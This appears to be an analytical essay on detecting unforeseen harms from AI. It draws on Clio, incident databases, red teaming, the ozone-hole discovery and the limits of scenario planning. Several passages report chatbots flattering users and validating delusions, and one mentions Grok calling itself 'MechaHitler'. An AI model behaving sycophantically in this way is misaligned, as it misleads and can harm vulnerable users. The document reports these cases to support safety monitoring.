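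The greatest gap in monitoring is what happens to people after they close the chat. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 gave the desired response in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. This measures what the model writes, not whether users start seeing their friends again. OpenAI has also worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but it says this work covers self-harm and harm to others, so it leaves out dependence. No company sees all of a person's chatbot use either, so someone who talks to three companies' chatbots for an hour each looks like a moderate user to all three.

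### Human purpose

Amodei is fairly hopeful about purpose. He thinks people can find it in stories and projects they love, without being the best at anything, if society stops tying self-worth to economic value. In the harmful scenario, AI takes over more of the valuable work. Some people lose their jobs, and others keep jobs where they aren't really needed, but both groups still judge themselves by what they produce. Those without work also lose a routine, colleagues and a place in the community, and some of them withdraw from life.

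Studies of people who lost work for reasons other than AI show what the early signs might be. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Time-use surveys, in which people record their day hour by hour, can detect the same kind of withdrawal. Hours spent alone, or days without any planned activity, would be better indicators than free hours, which would also rise if people were enjoying themselves.

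The effect on happiness can last. Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and reported in 2004 that people who became unemployed were less satisfied with life. On average, their satisfaction didn't fully recover, even after they found new jobs.

Other evidence supports Amodei's view that attitudes matter. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement. They had no job before or after, so their days can't have changed much, but society no longer expected them to work. If AI took most people's jobs, that expectation might fade for everyone, and losing work might hurt less.

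Marienthal is a reason for doubt, because people there withdrew even though nearly everyone was out of work. But they were also desperately poor, and Amodei's scenario assumes a rich society. Studying people who lose their work to AI but keep their income would be a better test, though there are probably too few of them so far.

The choice of survey question also matters. Oishi and Diener compared 132 countries in 2014 and found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives but less likely to say that life had an important purpose or meaning. If AI makes a country richer, people's satisfaction could therefore rise while their sense of purpose declines. The UK's statistics office has measured both since 2011 by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives and how worthwhile they feel the things they do are.

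A threshold should be based on the share of people who give low scores on the second question. Suppose that 4% of people in jobs exposed to AI give a score below 5, and that a government wants to review its policies if this share reaches 5%. With 1,000 people in each survey, chance alone could move the result by more than a percentage point in either direction. The government would need about 6,700 people in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%. Surveys of that size are affordable, but few general surveys include that many people from a handful of occupations.

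Labour surveys record whether people have jobs but rarely whether they feel needed in them. An accountant who spends all day approving an AI's work counts as employed even if she no longer sees any point in it. Surveys could start to measure this with one extra question, asking workers whether anyone would notice if they did their jobs badly.

### Why slow changes make weak indicators

Loneliness, distress and loss of purpose change slowly and have many causes, which weakens them as indicators in several ways.

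National averages dilute the effect, even when many people are badly hurt. If 2% of UK adults, more than a million people, lost their work to AI and each rated their life one point lower, the country's average would fall by 0.02. That is less than a tenth of the fall in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when average life satisfaction in the UK dropped by about 0.3.

Loneliness can also rise for other reasons, such as housing costs or smaller families. Suppose it would rise in 60% of cases where AI was making people dependent and in 45% of cases where it wasn't. A planner who started with a 2% probability of this harm would raise it only to about 2.6% after seeing loneliness rise.

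People's standards also shift. Someone who has spent five years talking mostly to a chatbot may stop thinking of himself as lonely, and give the same survey answer as before even though his life has become much emptier. Questions about behaviour, such as how many friends he saw last week, are less affected by this than questions about feelings.

Finally, to tell whether AI is responsible, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who use it less or started later, and that group is disappearing. They can still find such people by comparing regions, age groups or schools that adopted chatbots at different times. In the survey of 13- to 17-year-olds that Aquilina cites, only a quarter had used chatbots for mental health support. If nearly all teenagers that age do so within a few years, researchers can compare them only with records collected beforehand.

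## Monitoring that does not start from a scenario

Records kept for other reasons sometimes reveal a harm that no scenario described. The best-known example is the ozone hole over Antarctica, which a small British team reported in 1985 using measurements that began in 1956.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and fridges, could destroy it. The scientific consensus was that total ozone would fall slowly, by about 1% a decade, according to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) by Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on NASA's satellite data. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985), the paper that announced the hole, blamed this expectation on models of the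 atmosphere at 30° north, which people often accepted as estimates for the whole world.

Jonathan Shanklin joined the British Antarctic Survey in 1977 and had to work through a backlog of ozone readings on paper. According to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, he was preparing for an open day when the public was worried that Concorde and spray cans were damaging the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely, so he compared that year's readings from Halley, the survey's Antarctic station, with some from a decade earlier. He expected them to match, but they didn't. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley in spring was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades.

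NASA's software flagged satellite ozone readings below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, because nobody had reliably measured a value that low before 1983. It never deleted readings, although in the popular version of the story the satellite had recorded the hole years earlier and a computer threw the low readings away. The statistician Pukelsheim (1990) tried to trace this story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* and received a letter from McPeters correcting it.

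In mid-1984, when the NASA team processed the data from October 1983, the number of flags suddenly rose. The team checked the satellite against a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station was wrong because its operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths. The readings from Halley could have helped, but the British didn't send them to the shared archive. NASA's team still submitted a summary of the low values to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper came out.

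Joe Farman, Shanklin's boss, remembered it differently. A reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's blog post *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) quotes an interview in which Farman complained that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data. The conference summary is good evidence that somebody was. Schmidt blames the delay on poor communication between research groups. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but his letter went to a centre that didn't run the ozone satellites.

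The case is weaker evidence for open-ended monitoring than it first appears, because ozone loss was already a known unknown, and Shanklin made his comparison because people were worried about it. The location, size and speed of the loss were the surprise. Still, nobody at Halley in 1956 could have been looking for damage from CFCs, and without the early readings, Shanklin would have had nothing to compare with the new ones.

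The number of readings that NASA's software flagged and set aside was itself a warning. An AI company could use its routine records in the same way, by counting the complaints its staff file under "other" and reading a sample whenever the number jumps.

### Grouping conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to look for patterns in conversations with Claude without staff having to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

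1. An AI model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the answers into numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and groups the conversations accordingly.
3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group.
4. Clio arranges the groups from broad to narrow, and staff browse them on a map.

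For general research, Clio also discards groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a model removes summaries that reveal private information. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio sorts conversations accurately, but not that it reveals unforeseen harms. A better test of that would be to hide an odd pattern in the artificial conversations, at several frequencies, and see how common the pattern had to be before analysts noticed it.

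Clio has found things that nobody would have spotted in a single conversation. For example, many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic turned out to belong to one spam operation. Clio also led staff to accounts reselling access to Claude, and showed that Anthropic's safety filters were mistaking the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters for harmful content.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for unknown unknowns after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections. Tamkin and colleagues report that these searches helped staff improve safeguards and remove accounts. Most of the election activity that staff removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules already banned. None of the abuses the paper describes in detail is a new kind of harm, so Clio has a much better record of finding unexpected cases of known problems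 than of finding unknown problems.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events. If a pattern appears in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of a million will contain about ten examples. A minimum group size of 50 would remove them. Anthropic drops this minimum in safety investigations, but Clio could still put the ten conversations in a larger group on a similar subject, where they would be hard to notice.

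Clio also analyses only what people type, so it can't show what they do afterwards. Someone who becomes isolated over a year might have 300 conversations about recipes, work and films, and Clio would put these into dozens of unrelated groups, none of which would look unusual.

This kind of monitoring also puts privacy at risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats and found that privacy protections like Clio's can fail.

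### Incident reports

Incident databases record harms that people have already linked to AI. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies mainly on news stories. Volunteers and staff submit articles, and editors group them by event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically.

In a database that depends on news reports, the number of entries for a harm depends heavily on how visible the harm is. Suppose that half the people whom a chatbot harms suspect the chatbot, a tenth of those tell anyone outside their family, and a journalist writes about one in fifty of those cases. The database will then contain one case in a thousand. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian in a city centre, the database will almost certainly include the crash. Comparing the two counts would therefore reveal little about which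 harm is more common. Such databases also contain few near misses, and they tend to miss slow changes, which rarely produce an event to report.

Drug regulators have a method that partly solves this problem. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention a side effect with the same share for all other drugs. Applied to AI, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Product | Reports | Reports that mention lost sleep | Share |
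|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| All other AI products | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |

Lost sleep is three times as common in reports about AI tutors as in reports about other products. Under a widely used rule, a ratio of at least two is worth investigating if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. Software can calculate the ratio for every pairing of product and harm, so nobody has to suspect AI tutors first. The ratio also stays the same if reports of all kinds double because more people have heard of the database.

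The ratio changes if publicity concerns only one harm. After a newspaper story about tired pupils and their AI tutors, parents will report more such cases, and the ratio will rise even if pupils are sleeping as well as before. The method also works only if somebody has recorded lost sleep consistently. If the report form has no field for it, the 30 cases may be scattered through the free text under "tired", "up all night" and "falling asleep in class".

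### Interviews and surveys

Most surveys ask about things researchers already have in mind. An open question, such as "What is different about your life since you began using AI?", lets people bring up something else. Researchers then sort the answers into themes and can turn a surprising theme into a fixed question for a larger survey.

A small number of interviews can reveal a common experience. If 5% of users have had it and would mention it, interviewing 30 randomly chosen users gives a 79% chance of hearing about it at least once. If the figure is 1%, the chance is only 26%, and researchers would need about 300 interviews to raise it to 95%.

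AI interviewers make 300 interviews affordable. Anthropic has such a tool, and may combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude. It may also compare the answers of people who take part in several studies. Such interviews could fill part of the gap that Clio leaves, because they can cover what happened after a conversation with Claude ended.

Interviews can only reveal changes that people have noticed and are willing to discuss. Someone who is happy with an AI that makes all his decisions may report nothing wrong, even if his sister has many concerns. The people worst affected may also be the least likely to volunteer for an interview. Researchers should therefore interview relatives, teachers and people who have stopped using AI, as well as current users.

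### Tests without a list of harms

Red teaming means asking people to probe a system for faults, usually before its release. Testers usually work from a list of topics, such as weapons, hacking and hate speech. In open-ended red teaming, they get access to the system, enough time, and instructions to look for anything worrying. They write down what they did and what happened, other testers try to reproduce the result, and the developer can then add a fixed test for that fault.

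In 2022, Anthropic ran a fairly open test in which several hundred crowdworkers chose their own ways to make a chatbot behave badly. It collected nearly 39,000 attempts. The workers found offensive language and subtler problems, such as unethical advice that involved no violence.

Fixed tests are far more common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing AI models. It classified 170 as tests of harms researchers already understand, and 33 as searches for new forms of those harms or other anticipated problems. Five covered problems researchers had documented elsewhere but rarely treated as safety issues, and only two looked for behaviour nobody had foreseen.

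In one of those two, from 2022, researchers had a language model write many test questions and found that larger models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI still had no release test for this in April 2025, when it released its sycophantic update, so finding a problem early doesn't guarantee that companies will watch for it.

Human testers also tend to try what they find interesting. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search, in which assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge areas and access, and the parts of society it could affect. A test manager could use these categories to assign combinations that testers might not choose themselves, such as persuasion and pension advice.

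Red teams can't observe indirect harms that take years to develop. Testers might notice that a chatbot discourages a user from seeing friends, but they can't see how a society would change if everyone had a chatbot for a decade.

### What companies and the EU Code promise

Companies' written policies contain very little about unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to score twelve companies' safety frameworks, which set out how each company will manage catastrophic risks. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on identifying unknown risks, where 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process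 for finding unknown risks.

The overall scores were also low, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but it would find almost no existing practice to adopt for unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised in these documents, which may differ from what they do. Anthropic was already using Clio to look for unknown unknowns but earned little credit here because its framework didn't commit it to doing so. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The scores are therefore strong evidence that outsiders can't hold companies to looking for unknown unknowns, but only weak evidence that no company is doing it.

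The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can sign this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also follow a structured process to identify other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the code, they should consider information from outside the company, including past incidents, and write scenarios for each risk they identify. Their testing must include some open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

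This obliges companies to look beyond a list, although each largely decides for itself how hard to look. The code also covers only risks that are specific to the most capable models and could have a significant effect across the EU. A company could reasonably argue that a gradual loss of purpose comes from AI in general, and so leave it out.

### What gets recorded, and who looks

None of these methods is completely open-ended, because somebody has to decide what to record. The scientists at Halley could discover a fall in ozone because their instrument measured ozone. If researchers use Clio to group conversations by the task the user wanted done, a lonely man who asks for a recipe every evening mainly to have company will be grouped with people who want to cook. A second run that grouped conversations by how the user seemed to feel might pick him out, but only if someone thought to set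 it up that way.

Who examines the results also matters. Japanese scientists saw low ozone over their Antarctic station and reported it in 1984, but few people noticed. An AI company usually holds the best data on its products, and has commercial reasons to avoid looking too hard or publishing what it finds.

Anthropic has begun to give outside researchers some access to its conversation data and models. In spring 2026, Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed and ran their own studies with Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Each had a sample of about 250,000 conversations, which excluded business customers, and Anthropic reviewed every result before sharing it. In October 2026 the company gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its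 models*. They can publish their assessments without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. These steps are useful, but teachers and nurses, who might recognise a pattern that AI researchers would not, still have no comparable access.

### Why each find needs a second test

A wide search will produce false alarms, just as following many indicators does. If an analyst checks 5,000 groups of conversations for unusual growth, and each has a 1% chance of looking unusual by luck, about 50 will be false alarms.

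A simple precaution is to divide the data before searching, look for patterns in one half and test them in the other. If the second test also has a 1% error rate, on average only half a false pattern will survive. But this protects only against patterns that arise by chance. If Clio misclassifies sarcasm as distress, it will do so in both halves. A stronger test would be one that doesn't share this fault, such as interviews with users, another company's data or hospital records.

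The second test can also be wrong. NASA's team was right to check the satellite against a ground station, but the station was faulty and made them doubt a correct result. When two sources disagree, investigators should look for a third before they dismiss the finding, especially if the possible harm is serious.

### Warning signs of a sudden change

Some scientists have looked for statistics that could warn of a sudden change in almost any system, even when the cause is unknown. The best-known warning sign is critical slowing down. A stable system recovers quickly from a small disturbance. As some systems approach a tipping point, the forces that restore them weaken, and they take longer to recover.

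In a simple model, the system's distance from its normal level each month is

next month's distance = a × this month's distance + a random shock

Here a is the share of a disturbance that remains after a month. It also equals the correlation between one month's value and the next, known as autocorrelation. If the shocks have variance σ², the system's own variance is σ² / (1 − a²). As a approaches 1, successive months become more alike and the swings become wider:

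| Share of a disturbance left after a month (a) | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

This sometimes works. In an experiment published in 2011, ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a small North American lake. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the lake's food web had finished changing. But the ecologists measured the lake often, could compare it with a similar lake nearby, and knew how they were disturbing it.

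The method fails when a large shock pushes a stable system into a different state, because the system does not gradually weaken beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen reported in 2010 that ice cores showed no sign of weakening before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random shocks had probably caused them. A company can change a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people in a few days, which is more like a shock than a slow approach to a tipping point.

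Poor measurement can also hide a real change. A yearly survey that began in 2011 has only about 15 results. If the autocorrelation is about 0.5, its estimate from so few results has a standard error of about 0.2, so a rise to 0.7 would be hard to tell from chance.

Survey error can also hide the change. Suppose the true autocorrelation is 0.6 and half of the variation in the results comes from sampling error. The measured autocorrelation will be about 0.3. If the true figure then rises to 0.8 but the number of respondents falls to a third, the measured figure will still be about 0.3.

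Past successes can make warning signs of collapse look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers often test these signs on systems they already know collapsed. Some systems collapse by chance, and those that do are likely to have drifted slowly away from normal beforehand, which looks like critical slowing down. A fair test would also include similar systems that survived.

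For slow social changes, these statistics are therefore a poor substitute for knowing what to measure. They are more promising for things people can record daily, such as how long pupils take to return to their usual sleep after exams. Even then, slower recovery would show only that something might be changing, and researchers would still have to find out what.

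## How well scenario-based foresight has worked

Planners usually turn to scenarios because they can't use statistics to decide what to measure. But writing a scenario can distort the writer's judgement, and there is little direct evidence that scenarios help people detect harms earlier.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about twenty years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions, whom he called foxes, usually forecast better than those who explained most things with one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs.

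Scenario consultants try to make their clients less attached to a single view of the future by asking them to imagine several futures and write a full story about how each could come about. Tetlock tried this with experts on the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, the experts rated every outcome as more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

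Foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. They took the odd scenarios seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed them. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was stronger for scenarios about change than for ones in which things stayed the same. Adding detail to the scenarios also strengthened the effect.

Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't fix the problem. Suppose an expert starts with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and 25% that it breaks up. After writing several stories about a break-up, she still gives 75% to staying together, but her probabilities for the different kinds of break-up add to 83%. If she scales the total of 158% back to 100%, she ends up with a 53% chance of a break-up, more than double her original figure. When Tetlock's experts learned of their errors, the foxes tended to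 adjust their probabilities in roughly this way, while the hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts.

The exercises also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence against scenarios than the 158% total, because it comes from only two countries. Canada held together, but in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. If they had voted the other way, the foxes might have looked wise, even though their probabilities would still have been incoherent.

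### Why details make an event seem likelier

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had already proposed an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. In this theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then

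judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The important assumption is that support tends to grow when somebody unpacks a description into its parts. If A covers two possibilities, A₁ and A₂, that can't both happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated how likely it was that a random death had a natural cause. Their average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%.

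Support theory can explain a total like Tetlock's. Suppose there are four possible outcomes for Canada, each with one unit of support. An expert who judges one of them compares it with "anything else". If she thought of the other three outcomes separately, "anything else" would have three units of support, and she would give the first outcome 25%. Her four estimates would total 158% if she gave each outcome 39.5%, which would mean "anything else" had only about 1.5 units. Tetlock similarly says that vivid stories make it hard to keep the other possibilities in focus.

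The same mechanism explains why people in the fault-tree experiments assigned too little probability to "all other problems". Unpacking can therefore correct an underestimate or cause an overestimate. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so the students who judged the causes separately came closer to the truth. A planner who gives "something else" almost no weight may also improve her estimate by unpacking it. But if she unpacks only the scenario she is writing, she will probably overestimate its probability.

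Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely, even without unpacking. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the result it had imagined was more likely than the other group did.

These errors can change what a planner does about a watch item. In the food coatings example, one alarm raised the planner's estimate from 2% to 12.5%, which was too low for a recall. If writing the scenario had raised her starting estimate to 10%, the same alarm would have raised it to about 44%, and she would have recalled the coatings.

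"Dark Speculation" separates the writers from the underwriters, which helps, but the underwriters still read the stories. They could first write down a probability for the broad kind of event, then read the details and explain any change to their estimate. They could also read an equally detailed story in which little goes wrong.

### What trials of scenario planning measured

Controlled studies have found some benefits. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. When people say they are 90% sure that a figure lies within a range, it falls outside that range much more than 10% of the time.

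Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that students who worked through a scenario-planning process were less influenced by how a problem was worded and scored higher on a measure of decision quality.

These results are consistent with Tetlock's, because the same exercise can make a person's range of possibilities more realistic and their probabilities less coherent. The wider range may matter more to a team choosing what to watch, as long as the team gets its probabilities some other way.

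A four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011 tested training on a much larger scale. Collins says in *Better forecasting* that forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, in either scenario development or probabilistic reasoning. He describes the tournament as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their judgement.

The scenario training taught people to explore their assumptions, identify what was driving events, and consider the best and worst cases. It also taught them that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, and warned them against predicting too much change. Because the training included a remedy for the errors in Tetlock's exercises, its results don't show how well storytelling would work without one. The best-known figure from the tournament, a 6 to 11% improvement in accuracy, is for the separate training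 in probability.

The tournament measured accuracy on questions the organisers had already written, most of which had answers within about a year. Schoemaker measured ranges for quantities he had chosen. None of these studies tested whether scenarios help people notice a harm that wasn't on anyone's list. To test that, researchers could give two groups of teams the same stream of reports, ask one group to write scenarios first, and compare how soon each group noticed a problem planted in the reports.

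### The UK's plan for influenza

The UK spent years preparing for a pandemic. In its 2011 plan, the government told local services to prepare for up to 315,000 extra deaths from influenza. The pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus instead, and the disease was eventually recorded on more than 200,000 British death certificates.

Officials had thought of coronaviruses. The government's 2017 risk register covered new infectious diseases other than flu, including SARS and MERS, which coronaviruses cause. But it suggested that such an outbreak might kill up to 100 people. In 2016 officials had also practised responding to a MERS outbreak, and the exercise raised questions about quarantine and protective equipment. A coronavirus pandemic was therefore a known unknown, and the main mistake was assuming it would be small.

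*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), published in July 2024, gives the public inquiry's findings on how well the UK had prepared for a pandemic. Hallett, the retired judge who chaired the inquiry, concluded that "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic", according to the Western Standard, a Canadian news site. NHS Providers (2024), which represents England's public hospitals and other health services, lists the five major flaws she found in how the UK assessed risks. The first was that it relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. Another was that planners concentrated on coping with a disease's effects and neglected ways to stop it from spreading.

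The second flaw partly follows from the first. The 2011 plan assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it gave officials little reason to prepare mass testing or contact tracing. A scenario can thus narrow both the dangers and the responses that planners consider. If the team had included even one disease that contact tracing could contain, somebody would have had to ask how many tracers the country had.

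Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including how several risks might combine. Her other main recommendations, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), were a much simpler system for emergency planning, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and an independent statutory body to oversee preparation. She also wanted the Cabinet Office to lead preparations for emergencies that affect the whole country. The UK government responded by reviewing national resilience and setting up a single Cabinet committee.

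The case against planning from one scenario is strong, but some of the preparations did carry over:

| Preparation | What planners had in mind | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile of antiviral drugs | Influenza | The drugs didn't work against a coronavirus |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | Influenza | Hospitals used the masks and gloves, but the stockpile had no gowns |
| Draft emergency law | Influenza | Officials adapted it into the Coronavirus Act |
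| Research on a MERS vaccine | A different coronavirus | Oxford researchers used the same method for a Covid-19 vaccine |
| Plan for a hospital study of patients | Any serious new infection | Doctors began using it in January |

The drugs depended on the exact virus, so they were useless. The masks, the law and the study depended on features that many epidemics share, such as patients who infect hospital staff. An inaccurate scenario can still help if people use it to make preparations that don't depend on its exact details.

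It's hard to tell how much the flu plan helped, because nobody knows what the UK would have done without it. Influenza was a sensible disease to plan for, since it had caused four pandemics since 1918, but that doesn't justify planning for so little else. South Korea improved its testing and tracing after an outbreak of MERS in 2015, and this served it well in 2020. It too had prepared for a repeat of its last outbreak, but it was luckier than the UK because the next one was closer to what it had planned for.

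British planners now consider diseases that spread by five routes, including through the air, by touch and through insects. This resembles the advice to choose scenarios with different mechanisms. A plan for each route would have covered Covid-19 even if nobody had expected a coronavirus.

### Grading AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its programming, then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

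The writers included many specific predictions so that people could check them later, and in February 2026 they graded those for 2025 themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Some of the results were:

| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
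|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When the leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If every prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders consider computing power less central than what AI can do, so they preferred to average within each category first, which gives 58 to 66%.

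In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90%. This doesn't necessarily mean AI sped up, because the graders had dropped some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 programming scores, which had fallen behind. The largest error was about public attention, since a survey showed no rise in how much people were thinking about AI. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, but the graders saw no sign of this.

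This is a good record for such a detailed scenario, even allowing for the writers having graded their own work. But the grading covers only what the scenario included. To find out what it missed, a grader would have to start with what happened and check how much of it was in the text. Suppose nine of a scenario's ten predictions come true, but the world also suffers 20 new harms and the scenario mentions only two of them. Its predictions were 90% accurate, but it covered 10% of the new harms.

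*AI 2027* identified sycophancy as a fault but didn't connect it to the users it might hurt. In the scenario, researchers find in tests that OpenBrain's model is often sycophantic, but actual use no longer produces incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The graders name one possible counterexample, from July 2025, when the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They could have added the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was released to the public three weeks after the scenario.

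The project's forecasters try to allow for what their models leave out. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says he moved his own forecast later because of unknown unknowns. The model's median date for an AI that could outperform the best human programmers was December 2028, but he chose 2030 and now thinks his date looks better. Another forecaster, Brendan, thought the newer model was too confident about a similar milestone. It gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. Nobody can score either adjustment until the dates have passed. Both forecasters were also adjusting the date of a known event, which is much easier than adjusting a list of harms.

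### Comparing an old list with later harms

A better test of foresight would check lists of AI risks from before 2024 against the indirect harms that people have recorded since. A small version is possible with Sohl-Dickstein's *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, a list from September 2023 that covers risks from weapons and surveillance to job loss and addictive manipulation. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, was writing down his own worries, so the list is a fair sample of what a well-informed person had in mind.

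The table compares his list with six later harms. The first three come from the evidence on chatbots described earlier, and the others come from software, medicine and consumer electronics. For each harm, the last column gives a sign of the problem that predates his list.

| Harm recorded since | In the 2023 list? | An earlier sign |
|---|---|---|
| Some heavy users become dependent on chatbots | Named, as addiction to media that AI tailors to each person | In early 2023, users of the companion app Replika grieved when its maker changed it |
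| Chatbots validate users' delusions | Absent | In August 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard warned that this might happen |
| People send personal messages that a chatbot wrote, and regret it | Vague: society hands more and more decisions to AI | In February 2023 staff at an American university apologised for sending condolences written with ChatGPT |
| AI-written bug reports swamp software volunteers; the curl project stopped paying for reports in January 2026 | Vague: AI breaks institutions by making people more efficient at pursuing the wrong goal | In February 2023 the magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking stories because AI-written ones had flooded in |
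| Doctors get worse at working without AI; in Polish clinics, they found growths in 22% of unassisted colonoscopies, down from 28% | Absent | Pilots had lost flying skills through relying on autopilots |
| Data centres' demand for memory chips makes phones and computers dearer | Absent | Cryptocurrency miners had driven up the price of graphics cards |

One of the six harms was named, two appeared only vaguely and three were absent. Six harms are far too few to support a percentage, and choosing different ones could easily change the result.

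The closest match is also imperfect. Sohl-Dickstein imagined advertisers and political campaigns using irresistible images, sound and text to control people. Most people who became dependent on chatbots did so through long conversations they had started themselves. A company watching for manipulative adverts would have missed these cases.

The vague entries were still of some use. In one, he explains that many institutions work only because people pursue a stand-in for the real goal, and do so inefficiently. For example, a software project pays for bug reports because it wants safer software. As long as a report takes hours to write, most people will send one only if they have found a real bug. That stops being true when AI can write one in seconds. A planner who had read the entry in 2023 could have counted how many submissions each reviewer received at magazines, courts and software projects.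 This count would have been a good indicator, even though the entry doesn't mention any of these institutions.

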